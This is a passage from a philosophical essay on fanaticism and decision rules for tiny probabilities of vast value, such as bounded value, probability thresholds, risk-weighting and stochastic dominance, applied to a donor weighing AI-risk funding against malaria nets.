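Safety work could also make things worse. A commenter told Thornley that a small chance of averting a catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing one, and that many people in the field think some respected projects increase the risk but disagree about which. Thornley agreed that both chances matter. If a project has a 10 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 9 in 100,000 chance of causing one, it reduces the risk by only 1 in 100,000 on net. If the chance of causing one is instead 11 in 100,000, the project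 does harm on average, and adding more people to it increases the harm.

Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They are probably right about the field as a whole, but a donor needs to know how much more likely success is, and for which projects. Their 1 per cent estimate is for a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending, so it assumes that the donor can already tell helpful projects from harmful ones.

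## The argument that tiny chances of vast goods must win

People who call an argument a Pascal's mugging assume that nobody should give up something certain for a minute chance of something enormous. Some philosophers reject this assumption and defend fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, having that probability of getting some large enough good is better.

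### What fanaticism means

In this debate, fanaticism is a way of ranking gambles rather than excessive zeal for a cause. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) defines it using two options. The safe option produces a value *v* for certain. The risky option produces a value *V* with probability *e*, and nothing otherwise. A fanatic believes that for every *v*, and every *e* above zero, some finite *V* makes the risky option better.

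A fanatic thinks that giving something up for a chance of a benefit can be good however small the chance, as long as the benefit is large enough. Making some trades of this kind does not make someone a fanatic, since everyone who fastens a seat belt does that. For example, someone who would act on a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the world, but never on a 1 in 10^100 chance of anything, is not a fanatic.

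A person who maximises expected value is a fanatic only if value has no upper limit. Without a limit, the risky option wins once *V* is greater than *v* ÷ *e*. At a probability of 1 in a million, the prize must be more than a million times as good as the sure thing. But suppose no outcome can be more than 1,000 times as good as saving one life. A 1 in a million chance of the best possible outcome is then worth at most a thousandth of a life, so saving one life for certain is better.

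Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that people can also be fanatics without maximising expected value. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person may give a chance of gain less weight than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, a 1 in a million chance counts as 1 in a trillion. The prize then has to be more than a trillion times as good as the sure thing to be worth choosing, but such a prize is possible if value has no limit.

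### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness. They introduce it with a story, retold here about a dying woman. There is no afterlife, but God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each new ticket is for ten times as many years as the last, with a probability 0.1 per cent lower.

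| Exchanges so far | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | about 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each exchange looks worthwhile because it makes the expected number of years almost ten times larger. An hour later the woman has made 50,000 exchanges and holds a ticket that will almost certainly not work, and she dies that night.

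Anyone who ranks these tickets has to accept at least one of three uncomfortable positions:

- **Recklessness:** the last ticket is better than the first, and in general a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure good.
- **Timidity:** at some point the devil's offer is no improvement, even though the probability falls only slightly, and no larger prize would make it one.
- **Non-transitive preferences:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

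This choice arises for any sure good and any target probability, whatever the numbers in the story. For a person who is never timid, a large enough prize can make up for any slight fall in probability, and a finite number of slight falls will reach the target. If each fall lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent, about 11,500 of them will take it from certainty to 1 in 100,000, Greaves and MacAskill's figure for a billion dollars spent on AI risk. Each gamble in the series is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is therefore better than the sure good, which is what a reckless person believes.

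Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the third position aside, though they think it reasonable to take it more seriously given how bad the other two look. It also has a practical problem, because if the woman would accept every exchange but prefers the first ticket to the last, she would pay the devil to let her start again, and could keep doing so until she ran out of money.

Beckstead and Thomas challenge timidity with an example in which a timid person has very little to lose. Timidity may seem the most sensible of the three because even a slightly greater risk of losing something enormous is serious. In their example, a raffle offers a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the timid person would not accept a 9.9 per cent chance instead, no matter how many lives it might save. The organisers then change the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives, but in 1 per cent of the cases where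 she wins, a fault reduces the number to 999. After a second change, the prize saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs.

Each change loses one life in the unlikely case that the fault occurs, but multiplies the number saved by ten in a case 99 times as likely. After 1,000 changes, she has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and saves nobody if the fault occurs. This is the kind of gamble she refused. If her preferences are transitive, she must think at least one change was not an improvement, which is much harder to defend than refusing the devil.

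### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, and his main example is close to the billion-dollar choice. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that, he supposes, is certain to use it to prevent one death from malaria. Or she can fund speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, minds could run on positronium indefinitely, and her gift might lead to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson calls this Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first suggested computing with positronium.

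The chance that her gift makes the difference could be as low as 1 in 10^100. A fanatic still has to say the research is better, because some finite number of happy lives would be enough to make it better at that probability, and infinitely many are better still.

Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust his intuition. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to doubt our intuitions about small probabilities. However, the mistake in both studies was to ignore a chance of 1 in 100, and it doesn't follow that ignoring a chance of 1 in 10^100 is also a mistake.

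He therefore offers four arguments that do not assume people should maximise expected value. He does assume that "better than" is transitive and that a world's value is the sum of the value in the lives it contains.

The first argument generalises the devil's offers. Its premise, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a certain small proportional fall in probability. Together with transitivity, this leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson concedes that someone might reasonably find it easier to deny the premise than to accept the conclusion.

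His second argument is about what else a person must believe if they reject fanaticism. Suppose someone thinks that a 1 in a million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 100 lives for certain. We can then replace the 100 lives with smaller and smaller sure goods, and there are two possibilities.

One possibility is that the person prefers the gamble once the prize is large enough. They might think that a 1 in a million chance of saving ten billion lives is better than saving one life for certain. If we multiply the number of lives on both sides by 100, the choice is between a 1 in a million chance of saving a trillion lives and saving 100 for certain. The probabilities and proportions are the same, but the person no longer prefers the gamble. Wilkinson objects that a ranking should not depend on scale. The hundredth life saved adds as much value as the first, even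 though a hundredth apple may be worth less to someone than the first.

The other possibility is that the person never prefers the gamble, however slight the sure good becomes. Strangely, there must then be two probabilities between 1 in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than any prize at the higher one, however small. For example, a 3 per cent chance of saving a trillion lives might be no better than a 3.0000001 per cent chance of curing one headache.

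The second possibility is very hard to believe, but many opponents of fanaticism can accept the first. They may already think that people should be more cautious when more is at stake, or that additional lives matter less once there are enough of them. Those who do already reject Wilkinson's principle about scale, so this argument mainly shows what their view commits them to.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

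Wilkinson's two strongest arguments adapt an objection from population ethics. Some philosophers think that one world is better than another if the lives in it are better on average. On that view, whether having a child makes the world better can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives are part of the average. Critics find this absurd, since nothing we do now affects ancient Egypt.

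Beckstead and Thomas show that timid people face a similar problem. Imagine someone who thinks that a 50.05 per cent chance that 1,000 good lives exist is no worse than a 50 per cent chance of any larger number. The exact figures don't matter, because every timid person must accept some comparison like this. She can now choose either a 50 per cent chance of creating a billion good lives or a 0.05 per cent chance of creating 1,000. The first option is obviously better.

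Now suppose 1,000 people may have lived good lives in ancient Egypt and, by coincidence, did so in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed.

| Good lives | 50% of cases | 0.05% of cases | 49.95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second option | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Egypt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| First option and Egypt | 1,000,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second option and Egypt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

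With Egypt included, the first option gives a 50 per cent chance of about a billion lives, and the second gives a 50.05 per cent chance of 1,000. The timid person has already said that the second option is no worse, so she must change her mind about which option is better because of people whom neither option affects.

Wilkinson's version relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that few decision theorists reject, and doesn't need the coincidence. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. By itself, the principle does not rank a long shot against a sure thing, because the sure thing is more likely to save at least one life and the long shot is more likely to save a billion.

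However, the total value of the world also includes the past, and nobody knows exactly how good the past was. If we are uncertain enough, saving one more life hardly changes the chance that the total passes any given level. A 1 in a million chance of a vast prize could then raise that chance by more, whichever level we choose. Wilkinson shows that this happens if our uncertainty is widely spread and gives enough probability to extremely good and bad pasts. The long shot is then better by stochastic dominance alone. So someone who rejects fanaticism may have to say that the long shot is no better if they know what happened in ancient Egypt, but better if they are unsure enough about it.

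The last argument concerns a donor who is uncertain how good life was in the Indus Valley, home to a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists know less well than Egypt's. Suppose that years of research would tell her exactly. Wilkinson assumes that adding a known amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. On that assumption, a donor who rejects fanaticism already knows that, whatever the research shows, she will conclude that the long shot is no better than the sure thing. But until she does the research, she has to consider the long shot better. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and finds the donor's position far more absurd than fanaticism.

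### The St Petersburg game

These arguments seem to leave fanaticism as the least bad choice, but it has a serious problem of its own. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives saved if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected number of lives saved is:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

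This sum has no limit, so a person who maximises expected value and counts every life equally would rather play the game than save any finite number of lives for certain. But the game always saves a finite number, so this person must rank playing it above every result it can have.

Imagine two separate games. The person would swap any result of the second for a chance to play the first. That seems to make the first game better, even though the two are identical.

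According to Beckstead and Thomas, every fanatic has this problem, including those who don't maximise expected value. A fanatic must accept that some prize is so good that a 1 in 2 chance of it is better than saving one life for certain. A second prize is so good that a 1 in 4 chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, a third is so good that a 1 in 8 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A lottery that offers all these prizes at these probabilities is better than any of the prizes in it.

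In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses games like these against the arguments for fanaticism. The argument about Egypt is persuasive because of a general principle he calls separability: events that are the same whatever we choose should not affect which option is better. Building on a result that Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics, Russell shows that separability contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

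Wilkinson gives a simple version of the contradiction in a later paper. Suppose a St Petersburg game would create happy lives here, and we can choose between playing it only if a coin lands heads and playing it only if the coin lands tails. The two options are equally good. Now suppose a distant galaxy has its own game, which is played only if the same coin lands heads and always has the same result as ours would.

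| Total happy lives | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/4 | Probability 1/8 | Probability 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our game on heads, theirs on heads | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Our game on tails, theirs on heads | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If both games depend on heads, half the time neither takes place, and half the time both do, doubling the total. If ours depends on tails instead, exactly one game always takes place. The second arrangement is better by stochastic dominance, because it has two lives where the first has none and is otherwise the same. But the distant galaxy should make no difference, so the two arrangements should be equally good.

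Fanatics who accept stochastic dominance must therefore also let distant events affect their choices, at least in strange cases like this, so the objection about Egypt applies to both sides.

The argument about the Indus Valley has the same weakness. It relies on the principle that a person should not consider one option better now if they know they would not consider it better whatever they learned. Suppose a fanatic can play either of two separate St Petersburg games, and the second always saves one more life than the first would for the same sequence of flips, so the second is better. But whatever result the fanatic learns the second game has, they will wish they had the first game instead. So the fanatic also prefers an option that they know they would not prefer if they learned more.

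Russell can repair both arguments by limiting their principles. For example, if separability applies only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, the contradiction disappears and the case for fanaticism returns. But he sees little reason to accept only the limited principle. If distant events don't matter because we can't affect them, the number of possible outcomes should be irrelevant.

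Russell adds that the full principles favour the other side. A person can keep both separability and stochastic dominance by accepting a limit on how much value each region of the universe can add. An odd consequence is that once a distant galaxy is close to its limit, no improvement there could make up for a great loss here. He thinks that every consistent view is very strange, and he doesn't know which is true.

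### Wilkinson's answer

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that the general principle must be abandoned, but proposes a different limit. He suggests ignoring distant events only when they are statistically independent of our options, meaning that we could learn nothing about one from how the other turned out. The two games in the table depend on the same coin, so the new principle does not apply to them and the contradiction disappears. His argument about Egypt still works, because it does not rely on a coincidence between the past and the present.

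He also gives a reason to accept this principle without accepting the general one. If we split a choice according to what happened in Egypt, each part contains the same two options, with a fixed amount of value added to every outcome. The donor is comparing one pair of options again and again, rather than many different pairs that happen to give the same answer, so the answer for that pair should hold for the whole choice. This reasoning doesn't apply to the two separate St Petersburg games, because each possible result of one game leaves a different comparison.

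This is a better defence than excluding infinite gambles, and Wilkinson knows of no contradiction that follows from it. But he acknowledges that the new principle proves far more than fanaticism. Together with stochastic dominance, it supports almost every ranking that expected value gives, including those in ordinary gambles with moderate odds. Someone who accepted both could not prefer saving 10 lives for certain to a 50 per cent chance of saving 21. The argument was originally attractive because it seemed to reach fanaticism from much weaker assumptions than expected value. Anyone who thinks caution is reasonable in ordinary gambles therefore has a reason to reject the new principle.

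Wilkinson's principle also preserves less of the original intuition than it seems to, because distant events are not always independent of our own prospects. If advanced AI is easy to control on Earth, for example, it is probably easy to control on other inhabited planets too. In such cases, the principle doesn't rule out letting those planets affect what we should do here.

### What follows for AI risk

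If the argument for fanaticism succeeds, a donor cannot reject work on AI risk only because it is very unlikely to make a difference. But she still needs to know how much is at stake. At $5,500 a life, a billion dollars' worth of malaria nets would save about 180,000 people. A donor who maximises expected value should instead spend that money on AI work with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe if the catastrophe would be worse than the loss of about 18 billion lives.

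Another fanatic could require far higher stakes before funding AI work. If she weighs a chance by the square of its probability, and considers these two options on their own, the catastrophe would have to be worse than losing about 1.8 × 10^15 lives. If preventing it would save 10^14 lives, the number of future people in Greaves and MacAskill's pessimistic example, the first donor would fund AI work and the second would buy nets, although both are fanatics. Fanaticism implies only that some good would be large enough to justify taking a tiny chance on it, and the real future may not be that large.

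Fanaticism also would not show that AI work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, or that the 1 in 100,000 estimate is reliable. A fanatic has more reason than most people to worry about being wrong on these points, because her choices can depend on differences between tiny probabilities.

A fanatic would also have to compare AI work with every other long shot, including positronium research. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given very weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. If a tiny chance of some vast finite number of happy lives is better than a sure good, the same chance of infinitely many must be better too. So a fanatic cannot avoid Pascal's wager by pointing out that the human future is finite.

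Beckstead and Thomas describe a future society whose members are almost certain that infinite goods are impossible, and they are right. If its members were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for an infinite good instead of building a utopia.

Preventing human extinction might still be a good choice for a fanatic today, since a flourishing civilisation would be best placed to find an infinite good if one exists. But the trillions of ordinary lives that people usually give as the reason would hardly matter compared with a slightly better chance of infinitely many.

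Even people who doubt fanaticism may find it hard to avoid. Some philosophers think we should handle uncertainty about ethics the way we handle uncertainty about facts, by weighing the stakes under each theory. Beckstead and Thomas show that under this approach, anyone who gives fanatical theories any credence must have fanatical preferences. They suggest that this may be a reason to reject the approach. One alternative is to follow whichever ethical theory seems most likely. A donor who does that can ignore fanaticism as long as she thinks a non-fanatical theory is the most likely.

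A donor who rejects fanaticism can still choose AI work over the nets. She rejects it if there is even one sure good she would not give up for a tiny chance of any prize, however large, and that chance could be as small as 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson also cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the rest of the universe is wide enough for stochastic dominance to favour many long shots over sure things, at least down to probabilities of 1 in a billion. The estimate for AI is 10,000 times higher. If Tarsney is right about our uncertainty, and value adds up across the universe without limit, a large enough future could make AI work the better choice even for someone who is not a fanatic.

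## Decision rules that limit small probabilities

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* gives a finite version of Dyson's Wager. A malaria charity would certainly save a thousand lives, while speculative research has a 1 in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, yet few people would want to fund it. Several decision rules allow them to refuse, but the rules depart from expected value in different ways, so they can give different verdicts on a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe.

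Suppose that preventing the catastrophe would save 10^14 lives, the number of future people in Greaves and MacAskill's pessimistic example. A billion dollars spent on malaria nets would save about 180,000 lives.

### A limit on value

One way to stop tiny chances from outweighing everything else is to limit how good an outcome can be. If value is bounded, each extra life adds a little less than the one before, and the total never passes a fixed limit. Here is a simple formula with this property, for a limit of *B* lives:

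value of saving *n* lives = *B* × *n* ÷ (*n* + *B*)

With a limit of 100 billion lives, saving 180,000 lives counts as almost 180,000, and saving 10^14 counts as 99.9 billion. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10^14 lives is then worth about a million lives, so the donor should still fund AI work. She should also refuse Bostrom's mugger, who offers a 1 in 10^16 chance of 10^18 happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. If a life contains about 25,000 happy days, the limit is 2.5 × 10^15 days, so his offer is worth at most a quarter of a day.

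Both results depend on the limit. She buys nets if it is below about 18 billion lives, and she hands over the wallet if it is above about 400 billion.

The best argument for a limit is that the standard axioms of rational preference require one, as *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) explains. A limit also gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. With the formula above, the game is worth about as much as saving 36 lives for certain.

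The main drawback is ethical. With a limit of 100 billion, all the lives beyond the first 10^22 together count for no more than the first life saved. In Kosonen's example, a coin toss creates a vast number of happy lives if it lands heads and gives one person a headache if it lands tails. Someone near the limit might refuse to exchange this for a toss in which heads creates far more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches.

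A limit may also do little to strengthen the case for the nets. The calculation above includes only what the donor's money adds. If she instead applies the formula to everyone who will live, and the total is 10^14 people, the 180,000 lives count for about a fifth of one life whenever humanity survives, while preventing extinction still counts for nearly the full 100 billion lives.

### Ignoring small probabilities

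In the eighteenth century, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed solving the St Petersburg game by treating very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen reports several suggestions for how small they have to be:

- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. This was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore.
- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. This was how much likelier a 47-year-old man was than a 37-year-old to die within 24 hours, a difference he thought would keep nobody awake.
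- The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 in 10^16, but thinks that people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, holds that people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to. The first two thresholds are based on how sensible people already live. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* instead defends ignoring small probabilities on grounds of evidence, arguing that people sometimes have good reasons to treat a very low probability as zero.

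The probability in Bostrom's mugger case falls below all three thresholds, though only by a factor of five for Monton's. The chance of 1 in 100,000 for AI falls between Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's, so a donor would ignore it under Buffon's threshold but count it under Condorcet's or Monton's.

However, this assumes that the threshold applies to the probability of making a difference. The donor could instead apply it to the probability of each outcome. With a baseline risk of 1 in 1,000, the probability of a catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000 with or without the money, so even a follower of Buffon would count the reduction in risk.

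Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Her thesis examines three places where a small probability could enter the argument: the chance of a catastrophe, the chance of a very large future, and the chance that someone's action makes a difference. The baseline risk of 1 in 1,000 exceeds all the thresholds above. The donor can also ignore remote chances of 10^52 future lives, because AI work is already the better choice on expected value with 18 billion lives. The argument is weakest on the chance of making a difference, which depends on how actions are grouped.

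### Counting actions singly or together

At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, Condorcet's threshold corresponds to a gift of about $690 million. A donor who writes one cheque for a billion dollars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference, which is above the threshold, so she counts it. If she writes two cheques for $500 million, each has a 1 in 200,000 chance, so she ignores both, even though they fund the same research. With Monton's threshold, she would ignore the gifts only if she divided the money into amounts of less than five cents.

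Possible outcomes raise the same problem. Suppose the donor asks, for each day of the next century, how likely her money is to prevent a catastrophe on that day. The average chance is about 1 in 3.7 billion, which is below Condorcet's threshold. If she ignores every such chance, she ignores the entire original chance of 1 in 100,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule for ignoring unlikely possibilities depends in this way on how a person divides them up. Kosonen discusses treating all outcomes of equal value as a single outcome, which solves the problem of the days but not that of the cheques.

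Ignoring small chances can be disastrous when many people do it. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Suppose there are a million systems and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If every operator follows Buffon and ignores that chance, nobody fires, but if they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.995 per cent.

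The operators could consider what they can achieve together. But then an operator's duty depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and she can't influence them. Under this rule, a lone operator with the same 1 in 100,000 chance should do nothing, which is hard to accept when firing requires almost nothing of her. The donor also has to decide which group she belongs to: everyone who gives to the same project, everyone who works on AI safety, or everyone who tries to prevent any catastrophe.

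### Cutting off the extremes

A more careful rule, tail discounting, ranks all the possible outcomes of an action from worst to best and leaves out a fixed share of the probability at each end. Suppose the donor ignores the worst and best 1 in 10,000. If she buys nets, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, of which 0.09 percentage points remain after the cut. If she funds AI work, the chance is 0.099 per cent, of which 0.089 points remain. The full difference of 1 in 100,000 still counts, although it is smaller than the share she ignores. Because the rule depends only on the order of outcomes, dividing them more finely doesn't change the result either.

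Mixing gambles still causes trouble. Suppose the donor has a ticket that gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives, but only if an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance occurs. The overall chance is 1 in a million, so she considers the ticket worthless and pays $10 to exchange it for one that saves ten lives if the event occurs. If the event occurs, her old ticket's chance of saving the million rises to 1 in 1,000. She no longer ignores that chance, so she exchanges back. Whether or not the event occurs, she is $10 worse off than if she had kept the old ticket. Kosonen considers this kind of exploitation one of the most serious problems for anyone who ignores small probabilities. The donor could avoid it by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but she would then have to act against her later preferences.

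Tail discounting also gives no protection against Thornley's stranger, who claims he can rig a coin toss that will send everyone to heaven or hell. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, and the rule counts even a tiny change to it in full, because the change falls in the middle of the range. To refuse him on principle, one would have to ignore small *differences* in probability.

Such a rule leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone would always rather save one more life for certain than have a 1 in a million chance of saving any larger number. She faces a gamble with a million equally likely results, each of which saves at least a million lives. We add one life to every result and remove a million lives from the first. This is an improvement by her rule. We then add one life to every result again and remove a million from the second, and so on. After a million improvements, every result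 has gained a million lives and lost a million, so she has the gamble she started with.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of ignoring small probabilities either gives verdicts much like those of fanaticism or produces circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the situation. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes an intermediate view that permits a range of responses to extreme risks, as long as people avoid the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and its opposite.

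### Risk-weighted expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the standard theory. Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, gives a cautious person a way to put more weight on the worse results. For a gamble with two possible results, the formula is:

worse result + *r*(*p*) × (better result − worse result)

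Here *p* is the probability of the better result, and *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². For her, a 50 per cent chance of saving 21 lives is worth 0.25 × 21 = 5.25 lives, so she would rather save 10 for certain. The theory is attractive because she can prefer this without claiming that the twenty-first life matters less than the first.

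Caution might seem to favour the nets, as it does when the donor considers the AI work on its own. But the theory applies to everything that could happen, and humanity will probably survive whatever the donor does. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, her money raises the chance of survival from 99.9 to 99.901 per cent. The change in weight is:

0.99901² − 0.999² ≈ 0.00002

That is 2 in 100,000, twice the change in probability. The cautious donor therefore needs only 9 billion lives at stake to prefer AI work, half as many as someone who maximises expected value would need. She sees extinction as the result she most wants to avoid, much as a homeowner sees a fire.

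The effect reverses if she is pessimistic. With this choice of *r*, a small improvement in the chance of survival is weighted by about twice the existing chance. If she thinks humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, she gives the improvement about a fifth of its ordinary weight.

Caution can even count against preventing extinction if survival might turn out worse. Suppose the chance of extinction, valued at 0, is 50 per cent, and survivors have a 60 per cent chance of a good future, valued at 1, and a 40 per cent chance of a bad one, valued at −1. Reducing the chance of extinction to 40 per cent raises the expected value from 0.10 to 0.12 but lowers the cautious person's value from −0.27 to about −0.29, because the worst outcome becomes more likely. This result depends on the high initial risk of extinction. If that risk were 0.1 per cent and the other odds stayed the same,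 she would welcome a further reduction.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that a decision should be guided by the longer series of decisions it belongs to, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value throughout such a series. If a cautious person faced 10,000 separate choices between saving 10 lives for certain and a 50 per cent chance of saving 21, always taking the gamble would save about 105,000 lives, almost certainly more than the 100,000 she could be sure of saving. This is a good reason to be less cautious with small gambles, but it is less convincing for extinction, because later choices could not make up for the loss.

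Risk-weighting isn't a reliable defence against muggers either. The cautious person refuses Bostrom's mugger because she values his offer at only 10^−14 of a day. But unless she also puts an upper limit on value, she would pay him if he promised 10^33 days.

### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Tarsney proposed a more permissive rule in 2019: a person may choose any option unless another one stochastically dominates it. On its own, the rule excludes very little. It even lets someone prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, because the first is more likely to save anyone. The rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value of the world and are very uncertain how large that total is.

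Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. For any target for the total value of the world, measured in lives, the gamble can help to reach it if the world would otherwise fall short by up to two lives, and can cause a failure if the world would otherwise exceed it by less than one. When a person's uncertainty covers hundreds of lives, nearby totals are about equally likely, so the world is almost twice as likely to be in the first range as in the second. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching every target, which means it dominates doing nothing.

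The argument requires that the person's probabilities don't fall too steeply toward the extremes. In Tarsney's example, the person is 95 per cent sure that the total lies within a range of 1,000 lives. The person can accept a 50 per cent chance of causing one death in return for some chance of saving two lives. Expected value favours this gamble if the chance of saving them is above 25 per cent, and stochastic dominance requires it above about 25.2 per cent. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, the thresholds are 0.025 per cent for expected value and 0.3 per cent for dominance. Stochastic dominance therefore stays close to expected value at moderate odds but gives people more freedom to decline long shots.

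A long shot is never compulsory over saving one life for certain when its probability is below roughly one divided by the spread of the person's uncertainty. With a spread of a billion lives, that limit is 1 in a billion. But the nets would save 180,000 lives, so the limit is 180,000 times higher, about 1 in 5,600. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is below this, so the donor may choose either option. Dominance requires her to fund AI work only if the spread of her uncertainty is more than about 18 billion lives.

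Such a wide spread is plausible for anyone who includes animal welfare. Estimates of how many vertebrates are alive today differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether the lives of past animals were good or bad overall. Tarsney finds that realistic figures for existential risk fall on both sides of the limit, though he thinks a careful analysis would probably show that the work is compulsory. People could still refuse more extreme sacrifices, such as wearing protective equipment every day in case they carry a new disease that could end humanity.

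Grouping makes no difference here. Half the money would save half as many lives through nets and have half the chance of preventing a catastrophe, so the verdict is the same. But if the donor's uncertainty covered more than about 400 billion lives, dominance would require her to pay Bostrom's mugger. Tarsney is willing to accept such results because he considers the argument for dominance much stronger than our intuitions about long shots. He says little about what happens if the universe contains infinitely many lives, a possibility he takes seriously.

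### Doing without a rule

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) rejects the search for a rule that covers every case. Instead of choosing between recklessness, timidity and non-transitive preferences, he proposes that we stop applying formal theories to cases that force that choice. He compares decision theory with quantum mechanics and general relativity, which are excellent theories even though physicists haven't reconciled them. People behaved rationally long before decision theory existed, and he sees the theory as a simplified model of what they do. He thinks we can reasonably ignore what it recommends when probabilities are small enough, with no exact cutoff.

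In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell called this a cop-out. He argued that anyone disposed to act in some way in every possible case will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, even without a formula. He thinks Schwitzgebel's view implies that these cases may have no right answer. Schwitzgebel replied that people don't have to commit in advance. If a devil really offered him 10^500 years of life, he would doubt much of what he believes about the world, and he can't say now what would be reasonable then.

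That is a sensible attitude to the devils and muggers of thought experiments, but it is less help to a donor who has to spend a billion dollars this year. A 1 in 100,000 chance is not obviously too small for the tool to work. But Schwitzgebel also thinks we should discount the extremely long-term future, so a donor who agreed with him would have to decide which future lives to count, and he gives no precise boundary for that either.

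### The billion-dollar choice under each rule

The table assumes that 10^14 lives are at stake and that the donor gives the money as a single gift. Its last column gives the results if a billion dollars would avert 0.01 per cent of AI catastrophes instead of 1 per cent, which lowers the chance of preventing one to 1 in 10 million. The bounded rules count only what the money adds. The figures for stochastic dominance are rough.

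| Rule | Bostrom's mugger | AI or nets at 1 in 100,000 | AI or nets at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no limit | pay | AI | AI |
| Value limited to 100 billion lives | refuse | AI | nets |
| Value limited to 10 billion lives | refuse | nets | nets |
| Ignore chances of making a difference below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | refuse | nets | nets |
| The same, below 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | refuse | AI | nets |
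| The same, below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | refuse | AI | AI |
| Ignore the best and worst 1 in 10,000 | refuse | AI | AI |
| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | refuse | AI | AI |
| Stochastic dominance, uncertainty of 1 billion lives | may refuse | either | either |
| Stochastic dominance, uncertainty of 100 billion lives | may refuse | AI | either |
| Schwitzgebel's proposal | may refuse | no fixed verdict | no fixed verdict |

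Under most of these rules, a donor can therefore refuse the mugger and still fund AI work at a probability of 1 in 100,000. The exceptions are rules with a probability threshold as high as Buffon's or a limit on value not much larger than the world's present population. But if the money were a hundred times less effective, three of the rules would no longer require the donor to fund AI work.

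## Where the probabilities come from

Several of these rules give different answers at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, but nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth. Nobody can count past AI catastrophes as an insurer counts fires, so any estimate, whether one in a trillion or 1 per cent, depends on judgement. Choosing a minute probability is a very confident claim that something will not happen, even though it can look cautious.

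### The many-gods objection

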